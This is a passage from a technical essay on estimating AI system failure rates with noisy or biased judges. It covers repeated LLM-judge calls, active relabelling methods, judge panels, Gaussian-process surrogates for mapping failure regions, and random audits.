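| 21 | 0.1% | 10.0% | 82.6% |

The column for partly persistent errors describes a judge with a 20% overall error rate that always gets the same 10% of outputs wrong and makes random errors on the rest. Repeated judgments cannot reduce its error rate below 10%.

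Suppose the judge's errors in Areas A and C are also independent between calls, at the same average rates as before, and the evaluator calls it five times on each of the 100,000 outputs. The majority vote catches 991 of the 1,000 failures instead of 900. False flags in Areas A and C fall from 1,950 to about 9, but in Area B they rise from 3,000 to about 3,400. The overall flagged rate improves from 5.85% to 4.4%, but a sampler that allocates tests in proportion to each area's flags would send 77% of its tests to Area B instead of 51%.

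Ameur and colleagues make the same point in general terms. Taking the majority of independent calls moves the judge's accuracy on each kind of output further from one half, raising it if it was above and lowering it if it was below. More calls can therefore increase or reduce the bias from borrowing another system's error rates.

### When a second verdict is worth more than a new input

For estimating an average, new inputs are usually the better purchase. If the evaluator tests n inputs drawn from a long stream of traffic and calls the judge m times on each, the variance of the estimated flagged rate is

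(V_b + V_w/m)/n

V_b is the variance of the flagging probability across inputs, and V_w is the average variance of repeated verdicts on the same input. In the example, V_b is about 0.023 and V_w is about 0.032. With 100,000 calls, judging 100,000 outputs once each gives a standard error of 0.07 percentage points, while judging 20,000 outputs five times each gives 0.12.

Repeated calls become worthwhile when running the system costs much more than calling the judge, as it might with a long simulation. The best number of calls per input is √((V_w/V_b) × (cost of a run / cost of a call)). If a run costs as much as ten calls, this gives 3.7, or about four calls per input. Neither repeating calls nor testing new inputs corrects the judge's bias.

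The case for repeats is stronger when the evaluator cares about particular outputs. After one call on every output, a second call on just the 5,850 flagged ones would leave about 2,650 flagged twice. Precision would rise from 15% to 31% with only 6% more calls, but the judge would pass about 90 real failures on the second call.

When an evaluator is mapping a failure region, the choice between rechecking a verdict and testing a new input depends on how noisy the judge is, how many untested inputs remain, and how close the doubtful input is to the region's boundary. If 2% of verdicts are randomly wrong, rechecking 100 randomly chosen verdicts will turn up about two errors, and testing 100 new inputs would probably teach the evaluator more. At 30% noise, the same recheck would include about 30 errors. In a large pool, the evaluator can often find an untested input very similar to the doubtful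 one, and testing it partly checks the doubtful verdict while adding some new information. In a small or nearly exhausted pool, the evaluator can only recheck inputs it has already tested.

A wrong label near the boundary also does more damage than one deep inside a region, where its neighbours outvote it. But the judge may be close to a coin flip there, and then a few more calls settle very little. (Statisticians who fit surrogate models call repeated tests replicates, and weigh them against new points in a similar way.)

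### Methods that choose what to relabel

In 2014 and 2016, Lin and colleagues studied the choice between relabelling an old example and labelling a new one. Their later method, impact sampling, picks the example, already labelled or not, whose next label should change the classifier most. Goh and Mueller (2023) report in *ActiveLab* that impact sampling takes too much computation for tasks such as image classification. They also say that the 2014 study was less favourable to relabelling than theirs, but that Lin and colleagues acknowledged that they had no effective active learning method that could relabel.

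ActiveLab scores labeled and unlabeled inputs on the same scale and requests a label for the input with the lowest score. For an unlabeled input, the score is a weighted average of the classifier's confidence in its prediction and 1/K, the probability that a random guess among K classes is correct. For a labeled input, the average also includes how strongly each annotator's label supports the current consensus. The weights depend on how often the classifier and each annotator have agreed with other people's labels.

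Suppose there are two classes, all the weights are equal, annotators match the consensus 80% of the time, and the classifier is 90% sure that each of two outputs is harmless. An output with no label scores (0.9 + 0.5)/2, or 0.70. If the other output has one "harmless" label, it scores (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3, or 0.73, so ActiveLab selects the unlabeled output, which has the lower score. If that label is "harmful" instead, the consensus is still "harmless" because the classifier outweighs the label, but the score drops to (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2)/3, or 0.53. ActiveLab then selects the labeled output for another label.

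Goh and Mueller tested the value of relabelling on sensor data from a robot, with 500 labelled examples, 1,500 unlabelled ones and simulated annotators. ActiveLab, which can relabel examples, did at least as well at every noise level as a method that only labelled new ones, and they conclude that relabelling "appears vital" above 20% noise. The other method also ranked inputs by a different score (the entropy of the classifier's predictions), so relabelling may not explain the whole difference. The setup was also close to the best case for relabelling, because a new annotator with independent random errors labelled each batch.

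Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025), in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, reach the opposite conclusion and never ask for a suspect input to be labelled again. Their method, Noise-Aware Active Sampling, builds on strategies that try to give every untested input a labelled neighbour. After each small batch, a filter separates labels that look right from those that look wrong. One version of the filter trains several simple classifiers on different parts of the data and rejects a label if fewer than half of them agree with it. The sampler then treats the area around a rejected label as untested and picks a new input there.

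Shafir and colleagues give two reasons for not asking about the same input again. The pool should contain enough similar inputs, and the same annotator will probably repeat the mistake. Their method improved classifiers on standard image datasets with simulated noise, though they report most of the gains as curves rather than numbers. On CIFAR100N, an image dataset in which 40% of the human labels are wrong, the gain was small. For such data, they use a version that gives less weight to areas around suspect labels, because hard inputs tend to cluster.

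This filter would fail in Area B, where the judge flags most of the stories. Classifiers trained on the judge's verdicts would also predict flags, so the filter would reject the 40% of verdicts that are correct.

In *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, Al Forhad and Shi (2026) ask the same annotator again. They fit a second classifier to the features a neural network has learned, with the widest possible margin between the classes. They score each label by combining its distance from the boundary with its consistency with similar examples, and the annotator rechecks the labels with the lowest scores. During training, the weight shifts from distance to consistency. Each example goes back to the annotator at most three times.

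With 30% simulated noise and the same total number of labels, the method eventually reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 88% when the examples to relabel were chosen at random. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the figures were 47% and 43%. In a harder test, the annotator confused similar digits, such as 7 and 1. After 50 rounds, the method reached 84.9%, ActiveLab 83.7%, and a learner that never relabelled 70.1%. ActiveLab was ahead after 25 and 35 rounds, so the evidence for relabelling is much stronger than the evidence for this particular method. At 10% noise, the relabelling methods did about equally well.

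### Can one expert stand in for several?

Al Forhad and Shi argue that asking several experts is mathematically equivalent to repeatedly asking one expert who has the group's average error rate. If an evaluator picks expert i with probability p_i, and that expert has error rate α_i, the average error rate is Σ p_i α_i.

The equation shows that one answer from the expert is as reliable as one from a randomly chosen member of the group, but it doesn't cover several answers. Suppose half of the experts never err and the other half err at random 40% of the time, so the average error rate is 20%. If the evaluator draws a new expert for every vote, a majority of five is wrong 5.8% of the time. If the evaluator draws one expert and asks them five times, the majority is wrong 15.9% of the time, because half of the time all five votes come from an expert with the 40% error rate. If the chosen expert's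 errors are persistent, so that they repeat the same wrong answer each time, the majority is wrong 20% of the time.

Their other argument misapplies the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare, independent events. They give the probability of k wrong labels as e^(−α)α^k/k!, where α is the annotator's error rate, and conclude that repeated labelling is guaranteed to reduce noise. But the expected number of errors should grow with the number of labels, and in this formula it stays at α. With α at 0.2, the formula gives a probability of about 2 in a million for five wrong labels. Even if errors are independent, the chance that all five labels are wrong is 320 in a million, and the chance that the majority is wrong is 5.8%.

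Al Forhad and Shi acknowledge that real errors may be correlated and call the model a first-order approximation. Their experiments can't settle the question, because in them relabelling could help only because the simulated annotator sometimes changed its answer. Shafir and colleagues accept that relabelling could be worthwhile with several annotators, or with one who is known to change their mind.

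Several of the studies described earlier found that language-model judges are highly consistent, which favours Shafir's assumption for these judges. An evaluator can check this cheaply by asking the judge again about outputs it got wrong according to reference labels. If most of the wrong verdicts stay the same, repeated calls waste money.

### Spreading repeated calls by variance

If the judge does vary, some outputs need more calls than others. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) consider a judge that gives numerical scores, and try to allocate calls to minimise the largest error in any output's average score. If the evaluator knows each output's score variance, their rule gives the next call to the output with the largest ratio of variance to calls so far, so each output receives calls in proportion to its variance. With 100 calls and two outputs whose variances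 are 4 and 1, the rule allots 80 and 20, and both averages have a standard error of 0.22. With an even split, the noisier output's average would have a standard error of 0.28.

In practice the variances are unknown, so the method first calls the judge equally often on every output, then uses a cautiously high estimate of each variance. Saha and colleagues tested it on 1,000 responses with stored ratings from two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano. With GPT-4.1 nano scoring helpfulness, the method's largest error was 0.265 after 50,000 calls. Splitting the calls evenly gave a largest error of 0.413 with 50,000 calls and 0.291 with 100,000.

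Saha and colleagues conclude that the method cuts the number of calls by about half. Allocating 50,000 calls adaptively did better than spreading 100,000 evenly in four of the eight combinations of model and quality scored, and worse in the other four. The method begins with about 20 calls on every output, so an evaluator who planned to make only five per output would never reach the adaptive phase. They chose the setting that controls this phase because it worked well in their experiments, and they show that a poor choice can eliminate the gain.

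The analysis assumes that each score is the true score plus noise that averages to zero. Under that assumption, more calls bring the average closer to the true score, but if the judge is biased, the average approaches the judge's long-run average score instead. In the example, verdicts vary the most on Area B, so the rule would put about 38% of its calls on 5% of the prompts, and the evaluator would learn very precisely that the judge flags harmless stories 60% of the time.

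*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several judges with known costs and unknown variances. It weights each judge's scores by the inverse of their variance. A judge with a variance of 1 that costs one cent per call is a better buy than one with a variance of 0.25 that costs five cents, because averaging five calls to the first gives a variance of 0.2 for the same price. The danger is that a judge that makes the same mistake every time has no variance, so it would get nearly all the weight.

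### Ranking outputs with a biased judge

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to find the few worst outputs and pass them to an expert. A judge can do this by comparing outputs in pairs, but it may prefer longer answers or whichever comes first. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, study a model that includes these preferences. It extends the Bradley–Terry model, which ranks competitors from the results of their matches. The probability that the judge prefers output a, shown first, to output b is

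σ(θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ)

Here θ is an output's quality, x records a feature such as elaborate wording, c is the weight the judge gives that feature, κ is the judge's bias toward the first position, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability.

Comparisons alone can't determine c, even if the evaluator estimates everything together. Suppose a plain answer has a quality of 2, an elaborate one has a quality of 1, and c is 1.5. The judge then treats the elaborate answer just as a judge with no taste for elaboration would if its quality really were 2.5. In general, the evaluator can add any amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract it from c without changing any predicted verdict. Xu and colleagues checked 48 sets of real verdicts and found that the data fitted every value of c equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. The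 evaluator can estimate only κ from comparisons alone, by showing the same pair in both orders.

Software will still return a value for c, because the Bayesian version of the model starts from a prior, an assumption about which values are likely. The prior used here implies that quality is unrelated to elaboration, so the model attributes most of any apparent link between them to the judge's bias. The correction can help a lot when quality and elaboration really are unrelated. Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers that met this condition by design, and asked each judge to find the best five. For five cheap judges with strong biases, the correction raised the share of the true top five that the ranking recovered by 0.20 to 0.32. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 0.50 to 0.82. The correction made no real difference for the most capable judges, and for a simulated judge with no bias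 it lowered the share from 0.86 to 0.79.

When better answers tend to be more elaborate, the correction removes some of the credit they deserve for quality. It began to do harm once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. The correction helped on LLMBar, a benchmark with deliberately misleading answers, but hurt on two others, SummEval and Nectar.

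Xu and colleagues suggest two ways around this. An evaluator can get trusted labels for at least ten items and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with those labels. Or the evaluator can show the judge a plain and an elaborate version of the same content. Both versions have the same quality by construction, so any difference in how the judge treats them must come from c, which the comparisons can then identify.

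The selection rule also uses the model to pick the comparison that should most reduce uncertainty about which outputs belong in the top group, and skips pairs that are clearly inside or outside it. The rule beat methods that ignore the top group. Its advantage over standard adaptive selection rules disappeared when a repeated comparison could return a different verdict, so that advantage may not carry over to a live judge.

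Related work also uses human comparisons. *DIAL* (2026) estimates order effects separately, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to measure how well several judges match human preferences. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) studies how known discrepancies between judges and people should change which comparisons an evaluator collects.

### Panels of judges

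If three judges make independent errors, an evaluator can work out the failure rate and each judge's accuracy from the pattern of their agreement, without any reference labels. Asking one judge repeatedly does not provide enough information to do this. Statisticians have known the three-judge result since the 1970s, and Ameur and colleagues apply it to language-model judges.

Let θ be the failure rate again, and let J_j be judge j's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one. "Conditionally independent" means that once the true outcome is fixed, one judge's verdict says nothing about another's. Any remaining tendency to flag the same outputs must then come from real failures. The covariance between judges j and k, which measures this tendency, is

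c_jk = θ(1 − θ)J_jJ_k

The corresponding measure for all three judges together, the third central moment, is

T = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)J₁J₂J₃

Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances cancels the judges' accuracies and leaves

r = (1 − 2θ)²/[θ(1 − θ)]

Therefore θ(1 − θ) = 1/(r + 4). This equation has two solutions, and if every judge does better than chance and T is positive, θ is the one below one half. Three judges with the example's average error rates and independent errors would give r = 97, so θ(1 − θ) would be 0.0099 and the failure rate θ would be 1%.

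Two judges are generally not enough to determine the failure rate. Their verdicts give three numbers (two flagged rates and one covariance), but there are five unknowns (the failure rate, two sensitivities and two specificities). For example, two judges with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 produce the same data at a failure rate of 1% as two judges with a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.954 produce at 2%. A third judge of the same type would distinguish these cases, because the share of outputs flagged by all three would be 0.74% in the first and 0.56% in the second.

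The method fails when judges share weaknesses. Suppose three judges each flag harmless stories 60% of the time and treat the other areas as the example's judge does, with independent random errors on any one output. The formula then gives a failure rate of 5.4%, with a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.98 for each judge. These figures are plausible, so the evaluator couldn't tell from them that the panel is counting harmless stories as failures. Unanimous verdicts don't rule out shared errors either, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* showed that panels can be confidently wrong.

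If the evaluator knew the areas, applying the formula to each one separately would remove some of the dependence. Even then, the judges' verdicts within Area B would have zero covariance, and the formula predicts zero covariance both when no story is harmful and when every story is.

Real judges seem to share errors. In the AgentRewardBench analysis that Ameur and colleagues cite, dependence among judges was between 0.41 and 0.70, even for runs with the same true outcome and similar length, though two of the judges used the same underlying model. In Ameur and colleagues' simulation, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.85 to 3.4 percentage points as dependence grew to 0.231. Estimates that used reference labels for a random 10% of runs had average errors between 0.6 and 1.0 points throughout. An error of 3.4 points may be tolerable for an agent that succeeds about half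 the time, but it would make an estimate of a 1% failure rate useless.

An evaluator who can put a limit on the dependence between judges can report a range instead of a single figure. In one simulated case, the true success rate was 52.5% and the formula gave 50.2%. Allowing for the full dependence in that simulation gave 41.3% to 59.7%, a wide range that contains the true rate. The limit has to come from outside information, such as human labels, because the method has already used the information in the three judges' verdicts. Ameur and colleagues therefore recommend a random audit as the default whenever the evaluator can afford one, and use the panel to check how much the answer depends on assumptions about the judges.

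## Mapping a failure region with a noise-aware surrogate model

Many simulators return a score instead of a pass-or-fail verdict. A driving simulator might report the distance left between two cars after an emergency stop, with a score of zero or below counting as a failure. A score is more informative than a verdict because it also shows how close the system came to failing. A tester can use a surrogate model to predict the scores at untested inputs from those at tested ones, and so map a failure region with fewer runs.

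### Why noise that averages zero inflates the failure rate

If each reported score is the true score plus noise that averages zero, it seems that the noise should cancel out over many tests. Pires, Moustapha and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability analysis for data-driven noisy models using active learning*, show that it doesn't. Their simplest example is a structure whose strength and load both vary at random. The margin, strength minus load, has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, and the structure fails if the margin is zero or less. With normal distributions, the failure probability is

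Φ(−3) = 0.00135

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Noise with a variance of 0.25 raises the variance of the reported margin to 1.25, and the reported failure probability becomes

Φ(−3/√1.25) = 0.00365

The noise raises a margin as often as it lowers one, but far more structures have a true margin just above zero than just below it. It therefore creates more false failures than false passes. With a noise variance of 1, the reported failure probability is 0.017, more than twelve times the true value.

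More simulation makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct its error. A million runs would give 0.00365 plus or minus 0.0001, and importance sampling converges to the same value. The tester could run each structure ten times and average the scores, but that would take ten times as many runs, and the result, 0.00152, would still be 13% too high.

The bias also depends on how steeply the score changes near the boundary. If every true margin in the example were twice as large and the noise stayed the same, the reported probability would be only 0.0018. Where the score is nearly flat, a little noise can change its sign over a wide area.

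Whether 0.00135 is the right target depends on where the noise comes from. Pires and colleagues count wind-turbine simulators as noisy because they generate a new random wind field on each run. If gusts in that wind could break a real turbine, they are part of the risk, and averaging them out would understate the risk. Removing the noise makes sense when it comes from a measuring instrument or from numerical errors in the simulator.

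### Gaussian-process regression

The usual surrogate for this job is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Before any tests, the tester assumes that the score at each input follows a normal distribution and that the scores at nearby inputs are correlated. A covariance function sets the strength of the correlation. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = v exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²))

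Here v is the variance of the score before any tests, and ℓ is the length scale, which controls how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Together these assumptions form the prior.

Each test adds a reported score, which is the true score plus noise with variance τ². After the tests, the true score at any input x still follows a normal distribution, called the posterior. If the prior mean is zero, the posterior mean and variance are

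μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹k(x)

The vector y lists the reported scores, k(x) lists the covariances between x and the tested inputs, K holds the covariances among the tested inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The mean μ(x) is a weighted sum of the reported scores, and σ(x) measures the remaining uncertainty about the true score at x. Software usually estimates v, ℓ and τ² as the values that make the reported scores most probable.

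If the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.25 and a single test returns −0.5, the posterior mean at that input is −0.5/1.25, or −0.4, and the posterior variance is 0.2, so the probability of failure there is 81%. At a neighbouring input whose score has a correlation of 0.8 with the first input's score, the mean is −0.32, the variance is 0.49 and the probability of failure is 68%.

An interpolating model sets τ² to zero. At the tested input, its mean is exactly −0.5 and its variance is zero, so it treats the failure as certain. Its curve passes through every reported score, so it fits the noise and can show small false patches of failure where noise made a safe input look like a failure. It also can't fit two different scores for the same input.

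A regression model keeps τ² above zero, so it can change its prediction. If three more tests at the same input average 0.3, the average of all four is 0.1, and the posterior mean moves to 0.09, on the safe side. Tests at neighbouring inputs have a similar effect, so the model can average out noise without repeating any test. Pires and colleagues tried this on the structure example with inputs chosen in advance. Without noise, 100 tests were enough to recover the true failure probability, but at the higher noise levels it took between 1,000 and 10,000.

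This approach requires a meaningful distance between inputs. Numerical inputs such as speed and road friction have one, but an evaluator testing a chatbot would first have to turn each prompt into a list of numbers so that similar prompts end up close together.

### Rules for choosing the next input

To save tests, the tester can concentrate them where the sign of the score is in doubt. Bryan and colleagues proposed the straddle score for this in 2006:

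1.96σ(x) − |μ(x)|

An input's selection score is positive when the 95% interval for its true score includes zero, and the tester picks the input with the highest selection score. A multiplier larger than 1.96 spreads the tests more widely.

The U function, which Echard and colleagues introduced in 2011, divides |μ(x)| by σ(x), and the tester picks the input with the smallest ratio. This is also the input the model is most likely to misclassify, since the probability that the model has the sign wrong is Φ(−|μ(x)|/σ(x)).

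Van den Eijnden and colleagues adapted the U function to noise in 2021. Their version asks how much one more noisy test would reduce the misclassification probability. A test at x shrinks the variance there to

σ₊²(x) = σ²(x)τ²/(σ²(x) + τ²)

If the mean stays about the same, the reduction is

Φ(−|μ(x)|/σ(x)) − Φ(−|μ(x)|/σ₊(x))

The following table applies the three rules to three candidate inputs, with a noise variance of 0.25. The highest value in each column wins.

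| Candidate | μ | σ | Straddle score | Misclassification probability | Reduction from one more test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily tested, on the estimated boundary | 0 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 50% | 0 points |
| Near the boundary | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 16% | 3.7 points |
| Barely explored | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 7% | 6.6 points |

The original U function selects the heavily tested input, although another test there would hardly change σ, while the other two rules select the barely explored input.

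Stepwise uncertainty reduction, which Bect and colleagues developed in 2012, looks beyond the tested input. Lyu, Binois and Ludkovski (2020), in *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation*, adapt it to noisy scores in two ways. Their local rule is the same formula as the noise-aware U function. Their global rule estimates the misclassification probability that would remain at every input after a test at x, and picks the x that gives the lowest total. For this it needs the new variance at any other input u, which is

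σ₊²(u) = σ²(u) − c(u, x)²/(τ² + σ²(x))

where c(u, x) is the posterior covariance between the scores at u and x. The global rule takes more computation but gives credit to a test that also clears up the area around it.

If the surrogate ignores the noise and interpolates the readings, σ is zero at every tested input, so neither the straddle score nor the U function will lead to a retest of a misleading reading. A look-ahead rule that ignores the noise overestimates the benefit of a test, because it treats one test result as conclusive. For the middle candidate in the table, the predicted reduction would be 16 points instead of 3.7.

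With a regression surrogate, the uncertainty at an input no longer drops to zero after a test. Pires and colleagues warn that selection rules designed for noise-free scores then tend to keep choosing inputs in one small region and miss other failure regions.

Even the noise-aware U function can choose inputs poorly, depending on how the software computes σ. Lyu and colleagues use the uncertainty about the true score, which keeps shrinking as tests accumulate. Pires and colleagues use a variance that includes the noise, so it can never fall below τ². They show that once the variance reaches this floor, the rule prefers inputs whose predicted score is about 0.83τ from zero. When the noise is large, these inputs are not close to the boundary.

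### How the rules performed

Pires and colleagues tested the noise-aware U function by adding noise to problems with known answers. Two of the problems are standard test functions with two inputs, one of which has four separate failure regions. They repeated each run 50 times, starting with 10 tests and adding 600. The estimates converged to the true failure probabilities, 0.0045 and 0.00098, after about 200 tests.

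The third problem, a five-storey building frame with 21 uncertain loads and material properties, was harder. The frame fails if its top moves by more than 50 mm, and the simulated measuring device had a typical error of 10 mm. The true failure probability was 0.0051, but the noise made it appear to be 0.0170. After 150 initial tests and 1,000 chosen by the rule, the median estimate was 0.0073, which removed about four fifths of the bias but was still 43% too high. Choosing several inputs at a time gave better estimates than choosing one, and Pires and colleagues could not determine why.

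In all of these tests the noise was Gaussian and equally large everywhere, as the surrogate assumed. Lyu and colleagues deliberately broke that assumption with four kinds of noise. They used functions with one, two and six inputs, allowing 100, 150 and 1,000 tests respectively, and ran every combination of surrogate and rule 100 times. They measured error as the share of the input space that the surrogate put on the wrong side of the boundary. The table gives each surrogate's average error with six inputs, using the rule that worked best for it.

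| Surrogate | Weak heavy-tailed noise | Strong heavy-tailed noise | Mixture of Gaussian noises | Heavy-tailed noise that varies by input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, Gaussian noise | 3.8% | 5.3% | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Gaussian process, Student-t noise | 3.8% | 4.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Student-t process | 1.3% | 5.7% | 4.9% | 10.7% |
| Gaussian process on the sign only | 8.0% | 7.2% | 8.3% | 11.1% |

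Student-t noise allows for occasional extreme readings, so an outlier pulls the surrogate less. The surrogate with Student-t noise had the lowest error in eight of the twelve combinations of function and noise. A Student-t process instead replaces the normal distribution for the whole function with a Student-t distribution. It did very well when the noise was weak, but not when the noise was strong or varied by input.

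The best rule depended on the number of input variables. With six, the global rule gave the lowest error in 11 of the 16 combinations of surrogate and noise. With one or two, it did so in only 4 of 32, and Lyu and colleagues see little reason to use it there, given the extra computation it requires. They also tried the rules on a financial problem, deciding when to exercise an option on two assets. Adaptive testing with three simulations at each of 80 input points earned about as much as a fixed design with fifteen at each.

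A tester can also estimate a surrogate's error by averaging its misclassification probabilities. Lyu and colleagues found this estimate unreliable when the surrogate fitted poorly. Early in one two-input experiment, the sign-only surrogate's true error was much higher than estimated, so a tester who stopped because the estimate was low would have had an inaccurate map of the failure region.

### How often to repeat a test

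If a tester runs the same input r times and averages the scores, the noise variance falls to τ²/r, and the variance at that input shrinks by the factor

(τ²/r)/(τ²/r + σ²(x))

For the middle candidate above, one test removes 26% of the variance and ten remove 78%. Each repeat removes less variance than the one before, which again favours testing new inputs.

The main reason to repeat tests is to save computing time. The time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of distinct inputs, and an average of many repeats counts as one input. In *Adaptive Batching for Gaussian Process Surrogates*, Lyu and Ludkovski (2020) propose five methods that choose the number of repeats during the search. One chooses the input and the number of repeats together, to maximise the expected reduction in misclassification probability per unit of time spent running the repeats and updating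 the surrogate. This method repeats more as the surrogate grows and becomes slower to update. Another method can also add repeats at inputs tested earlier.

With two input variables and 2,000 simulations, a fixed design with ten repeats at each point had an error of 1.9% and took 119 seconds. The best adaptive method had an error of 1.8% and took 9 seconds, using about 38 distinct points instead of 200. With six input variables and 6,000 simulations, the fixed design was more accurate, with an error of 3.0% compared with 3.7% to 7.0% for the adaptive methods, but it took 32 minutes, while they took 2 to 5 minutes.

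A well-chosen fixed number of repeats per input can match the adaptive methods in both accuracy and running time. With 30,000 simulations, 100 repeats per input gave an error of 1.6% in under 8 minutes, while the most accurate adaptive method took over 16 minutes to reach the same error. But the best number depends on the budget and the noise, which a tester may not know in advance. Adaptive batching removes the need to guess it. It is less useful to an evaluator whose main expense is running the system or the judge, because it saves few of those calls.

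### What theory promises for finer maps

A different approach divides the input space into a grid and refines only the cells near the boundary. *An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Level-set Approximation* (Croci, Haji-Ali and Powell, 2025) proves how much this reduces the sampling needed when the scores are noisy. The algorithm approximates the score within each cell and compares the smallest absolute value of that approximation with the expected error for a cell of that size. If the value is small relative to the error, the boundary may pass through the cell, so the algorithm splits it and takes more samples at each point.

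To reach an error of ε, the expected cost is lower than that of a uniform grid by a factor of

ε^(−(p+1)/(αp))

where α is the rate at which the approximation improves as the cells shrink, and p describes how strictly the noise is controlled. If halving the cells cuts the approximation error to a quarter, α is 2, and for ordinary averages of random samples p is 2. The factor is then ε^(−3/4), or about 180 for an error of 0.001. That is roughly the number of cells along one side of the finest grid, as one would expect if the algorithm pays the full price only along the boundary.

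With the same values, halving the cells still requires 16 times as many samples per point. The proof also assumes that the score has no sudden jumps and that the average of enough samples at any point would be as close as desired to the true score. The second assumption fails if the judge makes persistent errors.

### Putting the judge's errors into the model

Some testers fit a Gaussian process to pass/fail verdicts instead of scores. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, do this for a car's cruise control. Their simulator labels each starting condition 1 if the car hits the one in front within ten seconds and 0 if it doesn't. They mostly test where the surrogate's straddle score, centred on 0.5 instead of zero, is highest, then concentrate importance sampling on the region the surrogate found.

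They treat the simulator's verdicts as correct, which is reasonable when the failure is a collision. With the running example's judge, a cutoff of 0.5 would select Area B, the harmless fiction, and leave out Area A, which has all the failures.

The sign-only surrogate of Lyu and colleagues suggests a better starting point. It gives each input a hidden value f(x), which follows a Gaussian process, and sets the probability of a positive reading to Φ(f(x)). If Φ(f(x)) is instead the probability that the system fails, it can replace q(x) in the earlier equation for the flag rate, where s and t are the judge's sensitivity and specificity:

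P(flag | x) = (1 − t) + (s + t − 1)Φ(f(x))

The probability of a pass is one minus this, and the likelihood of all the verdicts is the product of their probabilities. None of the benchmarks above tested this extension or its consequences below, which are inferences from the equations.

The main benefit is that a single false flag shifts the estimate less. Consider an input whose failure probability is either 0.1% or 50%. With a perfect oracle, one flag multiplies the odds in favour of 50% by 500. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the probability of a flag is 5.1% in the first case and 47.5% in the second, so one flag multiplies the odds by only about 9. The evaluator can also keep the original 5% threshold for the failure region, because the likelihood already accounts for the effect of constant error rates on the flag rate.

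A computational drawback is that the posterior for f is no longer a normal distribution. Lyu and colleagues approximate it with a normal distribution centred on its peak. If the judge can err, however, the posterior may have several peaks, one for each plausible division of the flags into real and false ones, and a single normal distribution could then approximate it poorly.

### When the error rates vary

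In the running example, a constant specificity of 0.95 cannot fit the data. A judge with that specificity would flag at least 5% of prompts in every area, but the actual judge flags only 2% in Area C. An evaluator who notices this might raise the model's specificity to 0.98 and keep its sensitivity at 0.90. The model would then reproduce all three flag rates exactly.

| Area | Flag rate | Failure rate in the fitted model | True failure rate | True specificity |
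|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21% | 21.6% | 20% | 0.96 |
| B (harmless fiction) | 60% | 65.9% | 0% | 0.40 |
| C | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0.98 |

The fitted model estimates an overall failure rate of 4.4% instead of 1%. Collecting more verdicts would not reveal this error, because both explanations give every possible set of verdicts the same probability.

The problem is general. The flag rate at x is a weighted average of s(x) and 1 − t(x), with the failure probability as the weight on s(x). If both error rates can vary freely, any failure probability from 0 to 1 fits any flag rate. A prior that makes the judge's error rates change smoothly will still produce an answer, but the split between real failures and false alarms will come from that prior. Xu and colleagues found the same weakness when they tried to estimate a judge's bias toward elaborate answers from its comparisons alone.

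Limits on the error rates help only if they are correct. If the evaluator assumes that specificity never falls below 0.90, a flag rate of 60% implies that at least 56% of the prompts in Area B cause failures. If specificity could be as low as 0.40, the failure rate there could be zero.

### What reference labels would add

If the judge's error rates are constant and known, a reference label is just a more precise verdict. Near a failure probability of 50%, one label gives as much information as about 1.4 verdicts from the example's judge, compared with the 2.5 calculated earlier for 5%. If the error rates vary in unknown ways, labels provide information that no number of verdicts can.

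A prompt that has both a label and a verdict can produce four results:

| Reference label | Judge's verdict | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Flag | Φ(f(x)) s(x) |
| Failure | Pass | Φ(f(x)) (1 − s(x)) |
| No failure | Flag | (1 − Φ(f(x))) (1 − t(x)) |
| No failure | Pass | (1 − Φ(f(x))) t(x) |

The label gives evidence about the failure probability, and comparing the verdict with the label gives evidence about the judge's sensitivity or specificity at that point. The evaluator could model s(x) and t(x) with separate Gaussian processes, so that labels at a few inputs also help estimate the error rates nearby.

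A few labels could expose the mistake in Area B. If 65.9% of its prompts really caused failures, the chance that ten random ones would all be harmless is about 2 in 100,000. Showing that Area B lies outside the failure region takes more labels. To rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, the evaluator would need 59 labels with no failures, unless the surrogate could use evidence from similar prompts.

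Borrowing is risky if the length scale is too long. Labels from harmless fiction will then also raise the estimated false-positive rate for neighbouring prompts, and the surrogate may classify correct flags there as false positives.

After 100 verdicts in Area B, the fitted model's estimate there would be about eleven standard errors above the 5% threshold, so the misclassification probability would be almost zero. The straddle score, the U function and stepwise uncertainty reduction would therefore all select other inputs for these labels.

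## Choosing which verdicts to audit

If a surrogate model is confidently wrong about Area B, an evaluator who uses it to choose audits won't collect the labels that would correct it. The evaluator can still get those labels by choosing audits at random, with a higher probability for some outputs than for others but never a probability of zero. A short formula combines the labels with the judge's verdicts to give an estimate of the failure rate that is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the judge is.

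### A prediction plus a weighted correction

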